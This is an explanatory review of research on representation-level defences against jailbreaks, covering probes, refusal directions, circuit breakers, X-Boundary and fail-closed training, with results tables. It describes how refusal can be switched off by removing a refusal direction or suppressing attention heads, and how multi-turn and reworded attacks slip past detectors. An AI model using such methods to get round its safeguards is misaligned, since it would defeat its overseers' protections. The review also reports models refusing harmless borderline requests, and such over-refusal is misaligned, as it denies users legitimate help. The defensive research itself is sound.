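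### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on a much broader mixture of about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Fomin trained each probe on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out.

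The main measure was AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a collection not used in training. The probe therefore misranked 88 pairs in 1,000 instead of 4. Across four models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

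At the default threshold, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Both figures are higher than Wang and colleagues reported for the same model, which suggests that varied training data helps, although the two studies used different classifiers and read different tokens.

Fomin also left whole categories out of training. Removing both collections of harmful requests lowered detection of such requests from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, lie close together in representation space, so training on one had helped the probe detect the other. But removing both collections of jailbreaks lowered detection only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and removing all three collections of injections lowered it only from 62.3% to 61.6%. In these categories, training on other attacks with the same label had barely helped. Developers therefore can't assume that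 a few examples of a category will cover the rest of it.

Part of the difficulty is that a probe can do well in training by detecting which collection a prompt came from. Most of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a prompt's source usually predicted its label. A separate classifier identified the source from the same representations 89.1% of the time.

Removing the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered average accuracy on new collections by 1.75 points. It raised detection of one set of injections by 21.4 points and lowered detection of another by 34.4, probably because the directions that identify a source overlap with those that identify an attack. Six other standard remedies changed the average by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely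 changed the AUC.

The failures were also hard to predict. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one set of injections, while the probe for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught none of them. Reading the Llama representation a few tokens later raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but cut detection of email injections from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer who has never seen a new attack can't know which setting will detect it best.

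All of these failures come from distribution shift alone, since no one was trying to evade the probe, as Fomin points out.

### Is there a more general signal?

If models answer correctly when asked whether a prompt is harmful, a probe might work better after the model has been asked to make that judgement. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe read the representation at the end of the instruction. The service then discarded the instruction and generated its reply as usual.

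They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, again leaving out one dataset at a time. Across nine datasets with malicious prompts, the instruction raised average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.911. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not help Llama. But asking it to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, helped almost as much as naming the real classes.

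David and Fomin also examined the geometry of the representations, which bears more directly on clustering. For each source of attacks, they found the direction from the average benign representation to the average malicious one. They then combined the directions from all sources but one and checked how well the combined direction ranked prompts from the source left out. Without any added text, the AUC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen. In these two models, different kinds of malicious prompt already differ from benign ones in broadly the same direction, which is some of the best evidence that a general signal exists.

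In Gemma, by contrast, the directions for different sources were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18, and the combined direction had an AUC of only 0.74. Adding any text after the user's message raised the AUC to about 0.93, and the classification instructions raised the average cosine to 0.90. Whether attacks share a direction therefore depends on the model and on where the probe reads its activations.

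A shared direction doesn't guarantee good detection. In the opening example, the new family centred at 3 has an AUC of 0.98 against the original benign class, yet the detector misses half of it because the family doesn't lie far enough along the line. The real probes showed a similar problem when David and Fomin set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts:

| Dataset left out | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction | Gemma, no instruction | Gemma, with instruction |
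|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 77.7% | 94.4% | 21.0% | 83.7% |
| HarmBench | 24.2% | 44.8% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 18.0% | 42.7% | 7.8% | 35.3% |
| Password extraction (Mosscap) | 4.9% | 31.6% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The percentages are the shares of malicious prompts detected. The instruction raised detection in every row, sometimes by a lot, but most attacks in the last two rows still went undetected. At this threshold, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" lowered Llama's average detection rate by 8.4 points, while the real class names raised it by 19.6. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

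#### What survives a successful jailbreak

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also looked for a general signal. They compared harmful requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B refused with disguised versions that the models answered, and measured activity along the refusal direction in each model. In the middle layers, much of this activity remained after a successful jailbreak.

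They traced the pattern to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Under attack, some heads, mostly in early layers, became less active along the refusal direction, while others, mostly in middle layers, became more active. Suppressing eight of the heads that became less active made Llama 3 answer about 95% of the requests it had refused, compared with 4% when 21 random heads were suppressed. A jailbreak can therefore disable refusal without erasing the rest of the signal. This agrees with the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

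The surviving signal was weaker, though. Average activity in the middle layers was about 28% lower for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 44% lower in Llama 2. This measure also ignores sign, so a head that an attack has pushed in the opposite direction still counts as active. The sample was small too, because it included only attack prompts where the model refused the original request and answered the disguised version. Of roughly 10,000 prompts, 176 qualified for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

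Yin and colleagues then built a detector that combines activity from places in the network where harmful and benign prompts differ clearly. It has no trained weights, but it needs labelled examples to find those places. They tested it on ten datasets using macro-F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. With Llama 3 8B it averaged 0.888, slightly better than WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content, which averaged 0.880. With Llama 2 7B it averaged only 0.752, and on HarmBench jailbreaks it did worse than checking whether the model refused (0.797 against 0.832).

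This is encouraging evidence about new jailbreaks but weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, because a jailbreak usually surrounds a familiar request with unfamiliar text. The HarmBench scores also call for some caution, since Yin and colleagues drew on HarmBench to collect harmful requests for their analysis of the heads.

### How far training moves a disguised request

A representation-shaping defence changes the model itself, and its effect on new inputs depends on whether training the model on one set of harmful texts also moves its representations of others. Simko and colleagues devised the mean minimum distance ratio to measure this. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with answers, and made ten altered versions of each. Five had random capital letters, and the others were translations into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian.

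For each altered version, they calculated:

ratio = |*a′* − *a*| / |*h′* − *h*|

Here *h* and *h′* are the representations of the original harmful text before and after training, and *a* and *a′* are those of the altered version. If training moves the original by 10 units and the Chinese translation by 6, the ratio is 0.6. Simko and colleagues kept the lowest ratio for each request, then averaged over requests and layers. A result near 1 means training moved even the least affected version about as far as the original, while a result near 0 means some version hardly moved.

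| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Ratio by Euclidean distance | Ratio by cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Triplet loss without clustering or separation | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Triplet loss without separation | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Full triplet loss | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Full triplet loss with hard negatives | 0.80 | 0.70 |

All the defences worked to some extent on the new kinds of input, and the full triplet loss did better than circuit breakers. This matters because people use translation and odd capitalisation to get around refusals.

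The ratio measures how far a representation moved, but not where it ended up. Suppose training moves a harmful request from (6, 1) to (6, −4) and a translation of that request from (6, 2) to (3, 6). Both move 5 units, so the ratio is a perfect 1, but the translation now lies on one of the benign points from the first section's example. The distance from each altered version to the new harmful centre would be a better test of clustering.

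The calculation also leaves out benign text. If training moved all Chinese text by a large amount, including harmless questions, the ratio would look excellent. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model answers the request. RepBend and the triplet loss without clustering or separation both scored 0.70 by Euclidean distance, but the embedding attack described earlier succeeded nearly twice as often against RepBend, as scored by StrongREJECT.

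The altered texts are also the same 159 requests in a new form. A high ratio suggests that a defence against an English request for a poison recipe will also work when the request is in Ukrainian. It is no evidence about whether the defence will work against a kind of misuse that was missing from the training data.

### Better data or better clusters?

The table gives a rough idea of how much the clustering terms contribute. Simko and colleagues trained their own versions on the same data, and the Euclidean ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.78 when they added the pull towards a harmful centre, then to 0.80 with the separation term. The published circuit-breaker model scored 0.63, although its loss closely resembles that of the version scoring 0.70, so differences in training data, training length and other details must explain that gap of 0.07. The clustering and separation terms account for the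 remaining 0.10 between the published model and the version scoring 0.80, with 0.08 of it coming from clustering.

Training data made a much larger difference to multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. In one experiment, *X-Boundary* kept the circuit-breaker loss the same and added examples based on such attacks to the single-turn training data. The last column also adds harmless examples near the boundary and the term that separates harmful from harmless representations. The figures are attack success rates on Qwen2.5 7B.

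| Attack | No defence | Single-turn data | Multi-turn data added | Boundary examples and separation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 76.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| RedQueen | 39.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |

Single-turn training had barely reduced ActorAttack's success rate, but adding multi-turn data cut it by about three-quarters. The same change reduced it from 36.5% to 16.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 46.0% to 15.0% on Mistral 7B. Adding the boundary examples and separation term didn't lower any of the attack success rates on Qwen. They were meant to reduce over-refusal, which the multi-turn data had made worse.

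However, the added examples came from ActorAttack, so the attack was no longer new to the defended model. The results for RedQueen and Crescendo are better evidence that the training carries over to new attacks. Both attacks' success rates more than halved on Qwen and also fell on Llama and Mistral.

It is less clear which part of the new data helped. For this training, *X-Boundary* paired harmful answers obtained through ActorAttack with single-turn versions of the requests, so the model may have benefited from seeing new kinds of harmful answers rather than new kinds of conversation. The paper also didn't test an equal amount of extra single-turn data for comparison, so some of the gain could come simply from having more data.

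The experiments suggest that coverage matters more than clustering against unfamiliar kinds of attack, while clustering helps a defence treat variations on a familiar request alike. The evidence for clustering is narrower, because it comes mainly from translations and random capitals. None of these studies directly tested whether clustering extends to a new kind of harm. To do so, developers could leave one kind, such as fraud, out of training and train two models on the same remaining data, one with the clustering terms and one without. They could then compare how often each model helps with fraud.

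## What happens to inputs near the boundary?

Training that moves harmful and benign inputs apart leaves a gap between them, and the training data doesn't determine where the boundary should run through that gap. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful points are at (6, 1) and (6, 3) and the benign ones at (1, 6) and (3, 6). The vertical line *x* = 4.5 separates them, and so does the horizontal line *y* = 4.5. The vertical line classifies a new request at (5, 5) as harmful, while the horizontal line classifies it as benign. Moving the groups further apart would allow even more boundaries that fit the data equally well. Training produces one of these boundaries, often near the middle of the gap, but requests may become dangerous at some other point.

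This matters because many real requests share features with both groups and fall in the gap. "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" mentions an illegal drug but is a health question. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask what dose of a medicine is fatal. Someone with a harmful aim can also split it into steps that each look mild.

### Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones

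Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, tested how detectors classify harmless borderline prompts. They trained simple classifiers on three models' representations of malicious prompts and ordinary instructions. They removed any ordinary instruction that made a model refuse, so the training data contained no harmless borderline cases. The classifiers separated new malicious and ordinary prompts well, but treated harmless borderline prompts much like malicious ones. Wording may partly explain this result, since the borderline prompts came from a different collection. Zhang and colleagues also translated Llama 3's internal states into the closest words. Ordinary prompts gave words such as "sure", malicious ones gave "sorry", and borderline ones gave a mixture.

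Other work links over-refusal to a prompt's position. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) uses closeness to the boundary to find harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse, including some that random sampling would miss. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models refused harmless questions more often when their meaning was closer to phrases that safety training had linked to refusal. Adding harmless training examples that resembled those phrases reduced these refusals.

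The model may still distinguish harmful borderline prompts from harmless ones in some layers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted representations from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The two kinds of prompt formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, so the overlap doesn't prove that the later layers stopped distinguishing the prompts.

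Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models learn to refuse. Harmful training examples all change the weights in similar ways, so their effects add up. The combined change is closer to the one that would teach the model to refuse a borderline prompt than to the one that would teach it to answer. Training on clear cases of harm can therefore make the model refuse nearby harmless prompts, even if every training label is correct.

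Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. Two of the defences refused fewer than 1% of questions about science, mathematics and programming. But they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of hand-written harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

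### Training on the gap

*X-Boundary* addresses over-refusal by adding harmless borderline examples to circuit-breaker training, along with a loss that separates them from refusals. Its retain and erase losses are the hold and push terms of circuit breakers, and the new loss is:

separate = max(0, cos(*r′*, *s*))

Here *s* is the original representation of a borderline harmless prompt with a helpful answer, and *r′* is the new representation of a harmful request followed by a refusal. The loss is 0 when the two are at least 90 degrees apart.

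Refusals are moved in order to separate harmful texts. According to the paper, the erase and retain losses together should send most harmful representations to where the refusals are, so moving the refusals should move the harmful texts too. The erase loss alone doesn't guarantee that harmful representations end up there, because it accepts any direction perpendicular to the old one.

The separate and retain losses can also conflict, because the retain loss penalises moving refusals. Suppose a refusal is at (6, 2) and a borderline harmless text is at (5, 5), so their cosine similarity is 0.89. To reduce it to 0, training has to move the refusal at least 5.7 units, to (2, −2). For Llama 3 8B, the weight on the erase and separate losses falls from 10 to 4 over 180 training steps, while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to 6.

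The borderline examples for Llama 3 were 500 prompts from OR-Bench, a large machine-generated collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. GPT-4o wrote helpful answers to them. The table shows attack success rates for three multi-turn attacks, followed by refusal rates on four sets of harmless prompts. "Refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. All the defences used training examples derived from multi-turn attacks.

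| Test on Llama 3 8B | No defence | Refusal training | Circuit breakers | Circuit breakers with borderline data | *X-Boundary* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.5% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| RedQueen | 25.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Crescendo | 34.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| XSTest (hand-written) | 6.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| OKTest (hand-written) | 9.0% | 42.3% | 27.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
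| OR-Bench (machine-generated) | 8.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| PHTest (machine-generated) | 13.67% | 57.33% | 52.00% | 35.33% | 28.67% |

The full method stopped attacks about as well as circuit breakers and refused far fewer harmless requests. But it still refused twice as many harmless requests on PHTest as the undefended model did. Refusal training, which has no clustering or separation loss, also caused severe over-refusal, so the problem isn't specific to defences that reshape representations.

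#### Borderline data and the separation loss

Adding borderline data to circuit breakers lowered the average refusal rate across the four sets of harmless prompts from 34.8% to 19.8%, and adding the separate loss lowered it further to 14.8%. The data also helped more than the loss on Mistral 7B, where they lowered the rate by 17 and 8 points respectively, and on Qwen2.5 7B, where they lowered it by 12 and 8.

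The data helped less on prompts unlike the training examples. On Qwen, it cut refusals from 34.0% to 6.3% on OR-Bench, but only from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest. Refusals on OKTest rose from 26.0% to 28.3%. The paper suggests that machine-generated training prompts transfer poorly to hand-written ones. This fits the Qwen results, but on Llama and Mistral the data helped about as much on the hand-written sets as on PHTest, which is also machine-generated. The data helped most on OR-Bench for all three models, probably because the training prompts came from the same collection. The separate loss had a broader effect, lowering Qwen's refusals to 10.4% on XSTest and 16.7% on OKTest.

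Adding more borderline examples generally reduced over-refusal but tended to increase attack success. In one test, 500 examples without the separate loss left the model almost as vulnerable as before. The best number also varied by model, from 500 for Llama 3 8B to 50 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a developer would have to search for it again with each new model.

Chen and colleagues also compared the effects of new training data and separation. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples, 100 of them harmless borderline prompts. Undefended Llama 2 7B answered only 26.5% of an especially hard set of harmless OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new data raised this to 66.0%, and adding a contrastive loss to separate harmful from borderline prompts raised it to 69.0%. Their full method, which also removes the part of the borderline examples' weight updates that overlaps with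 learning to refuse, reached 77.0%. The data again made the largest difference on Llama, but on Gemma 7B ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share answered from 62.3% to 58.1%, while the contrastive version raised it to 64.0%.

#### Retests by other teams

Some outside evidence supports the reduction in multi-turn attack success. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, *X-Boundary* cut attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. *MultiBreak* didn't test circuit breakers for comparison.

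Zhang and colleagues compared three of the defences, mostly on single-turn attacks. They used harder sets of harmless prompts, so even undefended Llama 3 refused 40% of them.

| Model and measure | No defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | *X-Boundary* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, attack success | 13.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, over-refusal | 40.3% | 45.2% | 76.0% | 41.8% |
| Mistral 7B, attack success | 46.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
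| Mistral 7B, over-refusal | 13.5% | 37.5% | 81.1% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attack success | 18.1% | 16.9% | 7.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, over-refusal | 15.1% | 15.6% | 64.9% | 15.0% |

On Mistral, the separate loss and borderline data again balanced attack success and over-refusal better than circuit breakers. On Llama, they reduced over-refusal by 3.4 points but raised attack success by 3.8 points, which is hardly an improvement. Neither method had much effect on Qwen. RepBend blocked the most attacks on every model but refused 65% to 81% of the harmless prompts, so part of its apparent robustness probably came from refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous.

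As another remedy, Zhang and colleagues give less weight in the erase loss to harmful texts that resemble borderline harmless ones. They also train the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, when it has more context for the decision. On Llama 3, this combination had an attack success rate of 8.6% and an over-refusal rate of 25.4%, a better balance than any other defence in the table. However, the weighting carries a risk, because training changes the model least in the region where harmful requests most resemble harmless ones, and an adaptive attack could target that region.

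#### Reasoning models

*X-Boundary* also tested two smaller reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek had trained both on the output of its R1 model. On the version based on Llama 8B, circuit breakers lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while the full method lowered it to 34.0%. Plain harmful requests succeeded 55.4% of the time without a defence, 52.8% with circuit breakers and 13.3% with the full method. Circuit breakers did somewhat better on the Qwen-based version, lowering ActorAttack's rate from 79.0% to 54.0%, but the full method lowered it further, to 43.5%.

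The paper suggests that reasoning models may have differently organised representations, or that the separate loss speeds up training, but it didn't test either explanation. Circuit breakers have needed longer training on other models too, so a longer run would be an obvious check. The reported over-refusal rates are also doubtful, because they are identical for the two models on all four sets of harmless prompts, which suggests a copying error. The printed rates are low, with a maximum of 12.0% on PHTest.

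### Costs far from the boundary

A defence can also damage answers to questions unrelated to harm. The clearest case is RepBend, which lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 75.36% to 49.05% in experiments by Simko and colleagues. Circuit breakers scored 75.44%, and the two triplet models scored 74.30% and 74.91%.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this damage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RepBend's score for written answers fell from 46.39 to 2.08. But its scores rose on both multiple-choice versions, where the model only has to rank answers it is given.

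A model can do well on mathematics problems and still refuse too many harmless requests. In the *X-Boundary* tests, circuit breakers lowered Llama 3's GSM8K accuracy by less than a percentage point but raised its refusals on PHTest from 13.67% to 52%. Mathematics problems lie far from the harmful group, so training can leave their representations unchanged while moving those of harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

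Some of these models produce garbled text when they mistake a harmless question for a harmful one. This is also worse for the user than an ordinary refusal, which at least shows that rewording the question might help.

### Do sharp clusters invite attacks at the boundary?

Sharp clustering might push attackers towards inputs just on the benign side of the boundary. There is some evidence that successful attacks end up there, but it comes largely from models without a clustering defence, so it does little to show that clustering causes this.

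Lin and colleagues found successful GCG prompts about halfway between the harmful and harmless centres in Llama 2 7B. They took the same measurements for other attacks and other undefended models. The table converts their distances into percentages, where 0% is the harmful centre and 100% is the harmless one. Each cell gives the average for failed attacks, then for successful ones.

| Model | GCG, stopped at first success | GCG, run to the end | PAIR |
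|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 50% | 24%, 39% | 59%, 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17%, 53% | 19%, 29% | 55%, 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45%, 48% | 43%, 48% | 61%, 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 49%, 52% | 51%, 50% | 57%, 55% |

In the three Llama models, successful attacks had moved further towards the harmless centre than failed ones. When GCG stopped at its first success, successful prompts lay about halfway between the harmful and harmless centres. Early stopping could explain this, because the search ended before it could move the prompts further towards the harmless centre. But when GCG ran to the end on the Llama 2 models, successful prompts lay closer to the harmful side, so a prompt can succeed without reaching the midpoint.

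PAIR's fluent rewordings lay beyond the midpoint even when they failed. Crossing the midpoint is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. The PAIR averages for successful attacks on the Llama models are rough because they come from only 6 to 12 prompts per model. In Gemma, successful and failed attacks hardly differed in position. Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna, but its centres were too close together for the measure to be informative.

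Other studies of undefended models found different patterns. *TERM* (2026) found jailbreaks spread over several regions of Llama 3.1 8B's representation space and overlapping with benign inputs. In *GUARD-SLM* (2026), automatically optimised jailbreaks formed separate clusters, further from benign prompts than plain harmful requests were. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks that connected the harmful and harmless clusters at one layer and lay in the harmful region at a later one. The first two studies rely on t-SNE plots, which show which points are neighbours more reliably than how far apart groups are, so the apparent gaps are weak evidence of real separation. Still, attacks clearly don't all gather along one boundary.

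#### The same attacks with and without circuit breakers

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a defence changes where attacks lie in representation space. The researchers took five successful conversations from Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer through mild questions, and examined the representations of the final answers in Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers.

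In the model defended with circuit breakers, benign and harmful training texts formed clearly separate groups, and the Crescendo answers lay mostly in the benign one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the same answer but replaced the conversation before it with a direct harmful request, the answer's representation moved towards the harmful group. Its position therefore depended heavily on the preceding conversation as well as on the answer's own words. The same pattern appeared more faintly in a two-dimensional plot of the undefended model's representations.

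They also trained a probe on each model's representations of single-turn texts. Both probes were over 99% accurate on new single-turn texts. As the researchers included more of the conversation, both tended to classify less of the harmful answer as harmful. This happened in both models, so circuit breakers can't be the only cause. In the defended model, the answers were largely inside the benign group instead of just across its edge, so a slightly stricter boundary would probably not have caught them.

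This comparison covers only five conversations, which the researchers chose because they had succeeded against the defended model, so the results don't show where blocked attacks would fall in representation space. The researchers also read different layers in the two models, and circuit breakers scatter harmful representations instead of clustering them. Their automated Crescendo attacks succeeded about 54% of the time against circuit breakers, only somewhat less than the 64% against the undefended model. *X-Boundary* recorded only 18% for circuit breakers trained on single-turn data, which suggests that results for this attack depend heavily on the targets and how researchers run it.

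No study appears to have run new attacks against the same model trained with and without clustering, then compared where the attack prompts fall in representation space. Such a study should compare relative positions, because clustering can increase every distance. It should also let attacks continue after their first success. Otherwise, prompts may end up near the boundary in both models only because the search stopped there.

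Clustering could still make the gap more dangerous if it raises the network's Lipschitz constant, because small changes to an input could then move its representation far into a region where the model's behaviour is largely untrained. The experiments above don't test this.

### A careful answer in the middle

A system could use two boundaries instead of one. It would answer inputs on the harmless side normally, refuse those on the harmful side, and give those in between a cautious partial answer or send them to a person or a stronger model for review.

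In the earlier example, benign prompts are centred at 0 on a line and harmful ones at 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the system answers normally below 2, refuses above 4 and responds cautiously in between, about 2.3% of benign prompts get a cautious response and almost none are refused. Harmless borderline questions might be centred at 3 with the same spread. With a single boundary at 3, the system would refuse half of them. With the two boundaries, it would refuse 16%, answer 16% normally and handle 68% cautiously. If these questions were harmful instead, using two boundaries would reduce the share answered normally from 50% to 16%.

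In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built training examples that would suit such a middle region. One model rewrote harmless prompts until a safety classifier flagged them, and another checked that they were still harmless. A third wrote answers that directly address the harmless part and either avoid the risky part or offer constructive guidance on it. The final dataset has 1,200 prompts of this kind and 1,200 aimed at safety.

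Fine-tuning on these 2,400 examples roughly halved over-refusal but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe responses, compared with fine-tuning on an equally large random sample from one existing safety dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, the over-refusal rate was 27.7% rather than 52.1%, and the average unsafe-response rate was 4.4% rather than 2.3%. On Qwen3.5 9B, over-refusal was 15.9% rather than 35.4%, and the unsafe rate was 9.7% rather than 5.1%. Li and colleagues didn't compare their partial answers with ordinary helpful answers to the same prompts, so the results don't show how much the cautious style contributed. They also trained on text alone, without a loss on the model's representations.

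Combining this approach with clustering would require changes to the losses, because the triplet defence trains the model to give a uniform reply, while a partial answer requires it to keep enough detail to tell which part of a request is safe. Developers could pull only clearly harmful texts towards a common centre and separately train the model to answer dual-use requests cautiously.

Partial answers could also let someone obtain a harmful procedure by asking for one harmless-looking piece at a time. Each piece might be acceptable alone, so a reviewer would need to see the whole conversation. But the system first has to select that conversation for review, and a middle region based on the same representations would miss most of the Crescendo answers that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, because they lay mostly inside the benign group.

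## Are several clusters or signals sturdier than one?

Several signals are sturdier than one if an attack that defeats one leaves the others working. Dividing harmful inputs into more clusters doesn't achieve this by itself. Better results have come from training a model to refuse in more than one way and from adding a second detector that makes different mistakes.

### Refusal along a single direction

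In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depended largely on one direction in representation space. A common estimate of this direction is the average representation of harmful prompts minus the average for benign ones. Adding the direction to a benign prompt's representation tends to make the model refuse, and removing it from a harmful prompt's tends to make the model comply.

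In the two-dimensional example, the harmful centre is (6, 2) and the benign centre is (2, 6), so the direction is (4, −4). Removing it means subtracting the part of each representation that lies along it. This moves the harmful point (6, 1) and the benign point (1, 6) to (3.5, 3.5), and the harmful point (6, 3) and the benign point (3, 6) to (4.5, 4.5). The two classes were well separated before the removal but are indistinguishable after it.

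Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the direction from four chat models and gave them 200 harmful prompts. Attack success rates rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. All six kinds of jailbreak prompt that Coalson and Hong tested also reduced activity along the direction, by up to 83%, without editing the model's internals.

One follow-up experiment suggests that this weakening causes the jailbreaks to succeed. On a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, an attack that scrambles the request lowered activity along the direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction while the model was answering, the success rate fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left the rate at 80%.

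Later studies found more than one refusal direction. In 2025, for example, Wollschläger and colleagues developed a method that finds them by optimisation instead of by comparing averages. But Coalson and Hong argue that the extra directions offer ordinary chat models little protection, because removing one still stops most refusals. They call these models "fail-open", meaning a partial failure leads to compliance.

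Compressing all harm into one region could make this weakness worse. Suppose benign prompts are centred at (0, 0) and two kinds of harmful prompt at (6, 0) and (0, 6). The average harmful representation is (3, 3). Removing the direction from the benign centre to that average moves the harmful groups to (3, −3) and (−3, 3), each still about 4.2 units from the benign centre. If training had merged both groups at (3, 3), the same removal would put them on the benign centre.

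This could help explain why, in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, removing the refusal direction once worked much better against the plain triplet defence than against circuit breakers, though the two models also differed in their training.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong's remedy is "fail-closed" training, which aims to keep a model refusing when part of its refusal mechanism stops working. Each round has three steps:

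1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the model's representations of harmful prompts, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts anyway, and to keep its predictions on benign prompts close to the original model's.

If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, the removal is:

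new *h* = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The loss is −log *P* + λ*D*, where *P* is the probability of a refusal with the directions removed, *D* is the KL divergence on benign prompts with no directions removed, and λ is 1. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds with 5,000 harmful and 4,700 benign prompts, then kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of prompts. Users run the trained model with no directions removed. The loss has no term for where representations should lie, so this method is an alternative to clustering.

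The table gives attack success rates averaged over six kinds of jailbreak. Latent adversarial training, the strongest alternative to the triplet defence on average, trains a model on internal states altered to produce harmful answers. The triplet defence uses its hard negatives in a similar way.

| Model | No defence | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
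| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Across all five models, fail-closed training averaged 1.6% and latent adversarial training 2.1%, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.051). The fail-closed models were also more useful, answering 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for the latent adversarial models. But half of that score comes from XSTest, and the fail-closed training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably raised the fail-closed models' score.

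#### Is redundancy responsible?

A controlled comparison suggests that several signals are sturdier than one. Coalson and Hong trained a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones. On Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against this variant as against the full method.

They also examined the ten directions found while training Llama 3 8B. With either method, adding any one of five directions to benign prompts made the model refuse more than 20% of them. But removing all ten raised the attack success rate to 97% for the variant but to only 1% for the full method. So even a model with several directions that each trigger refusal can lose its defences when they are removed, unless training forces it to develop others.

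In the full method's Llama 3 model, however, the directions from the last five of the ten rounds were almost inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in a non-linear way that no single direction captures. The first five directions were active but not fully independent. PAIR's reworded requests weakened the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%.

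#### Where it still fails

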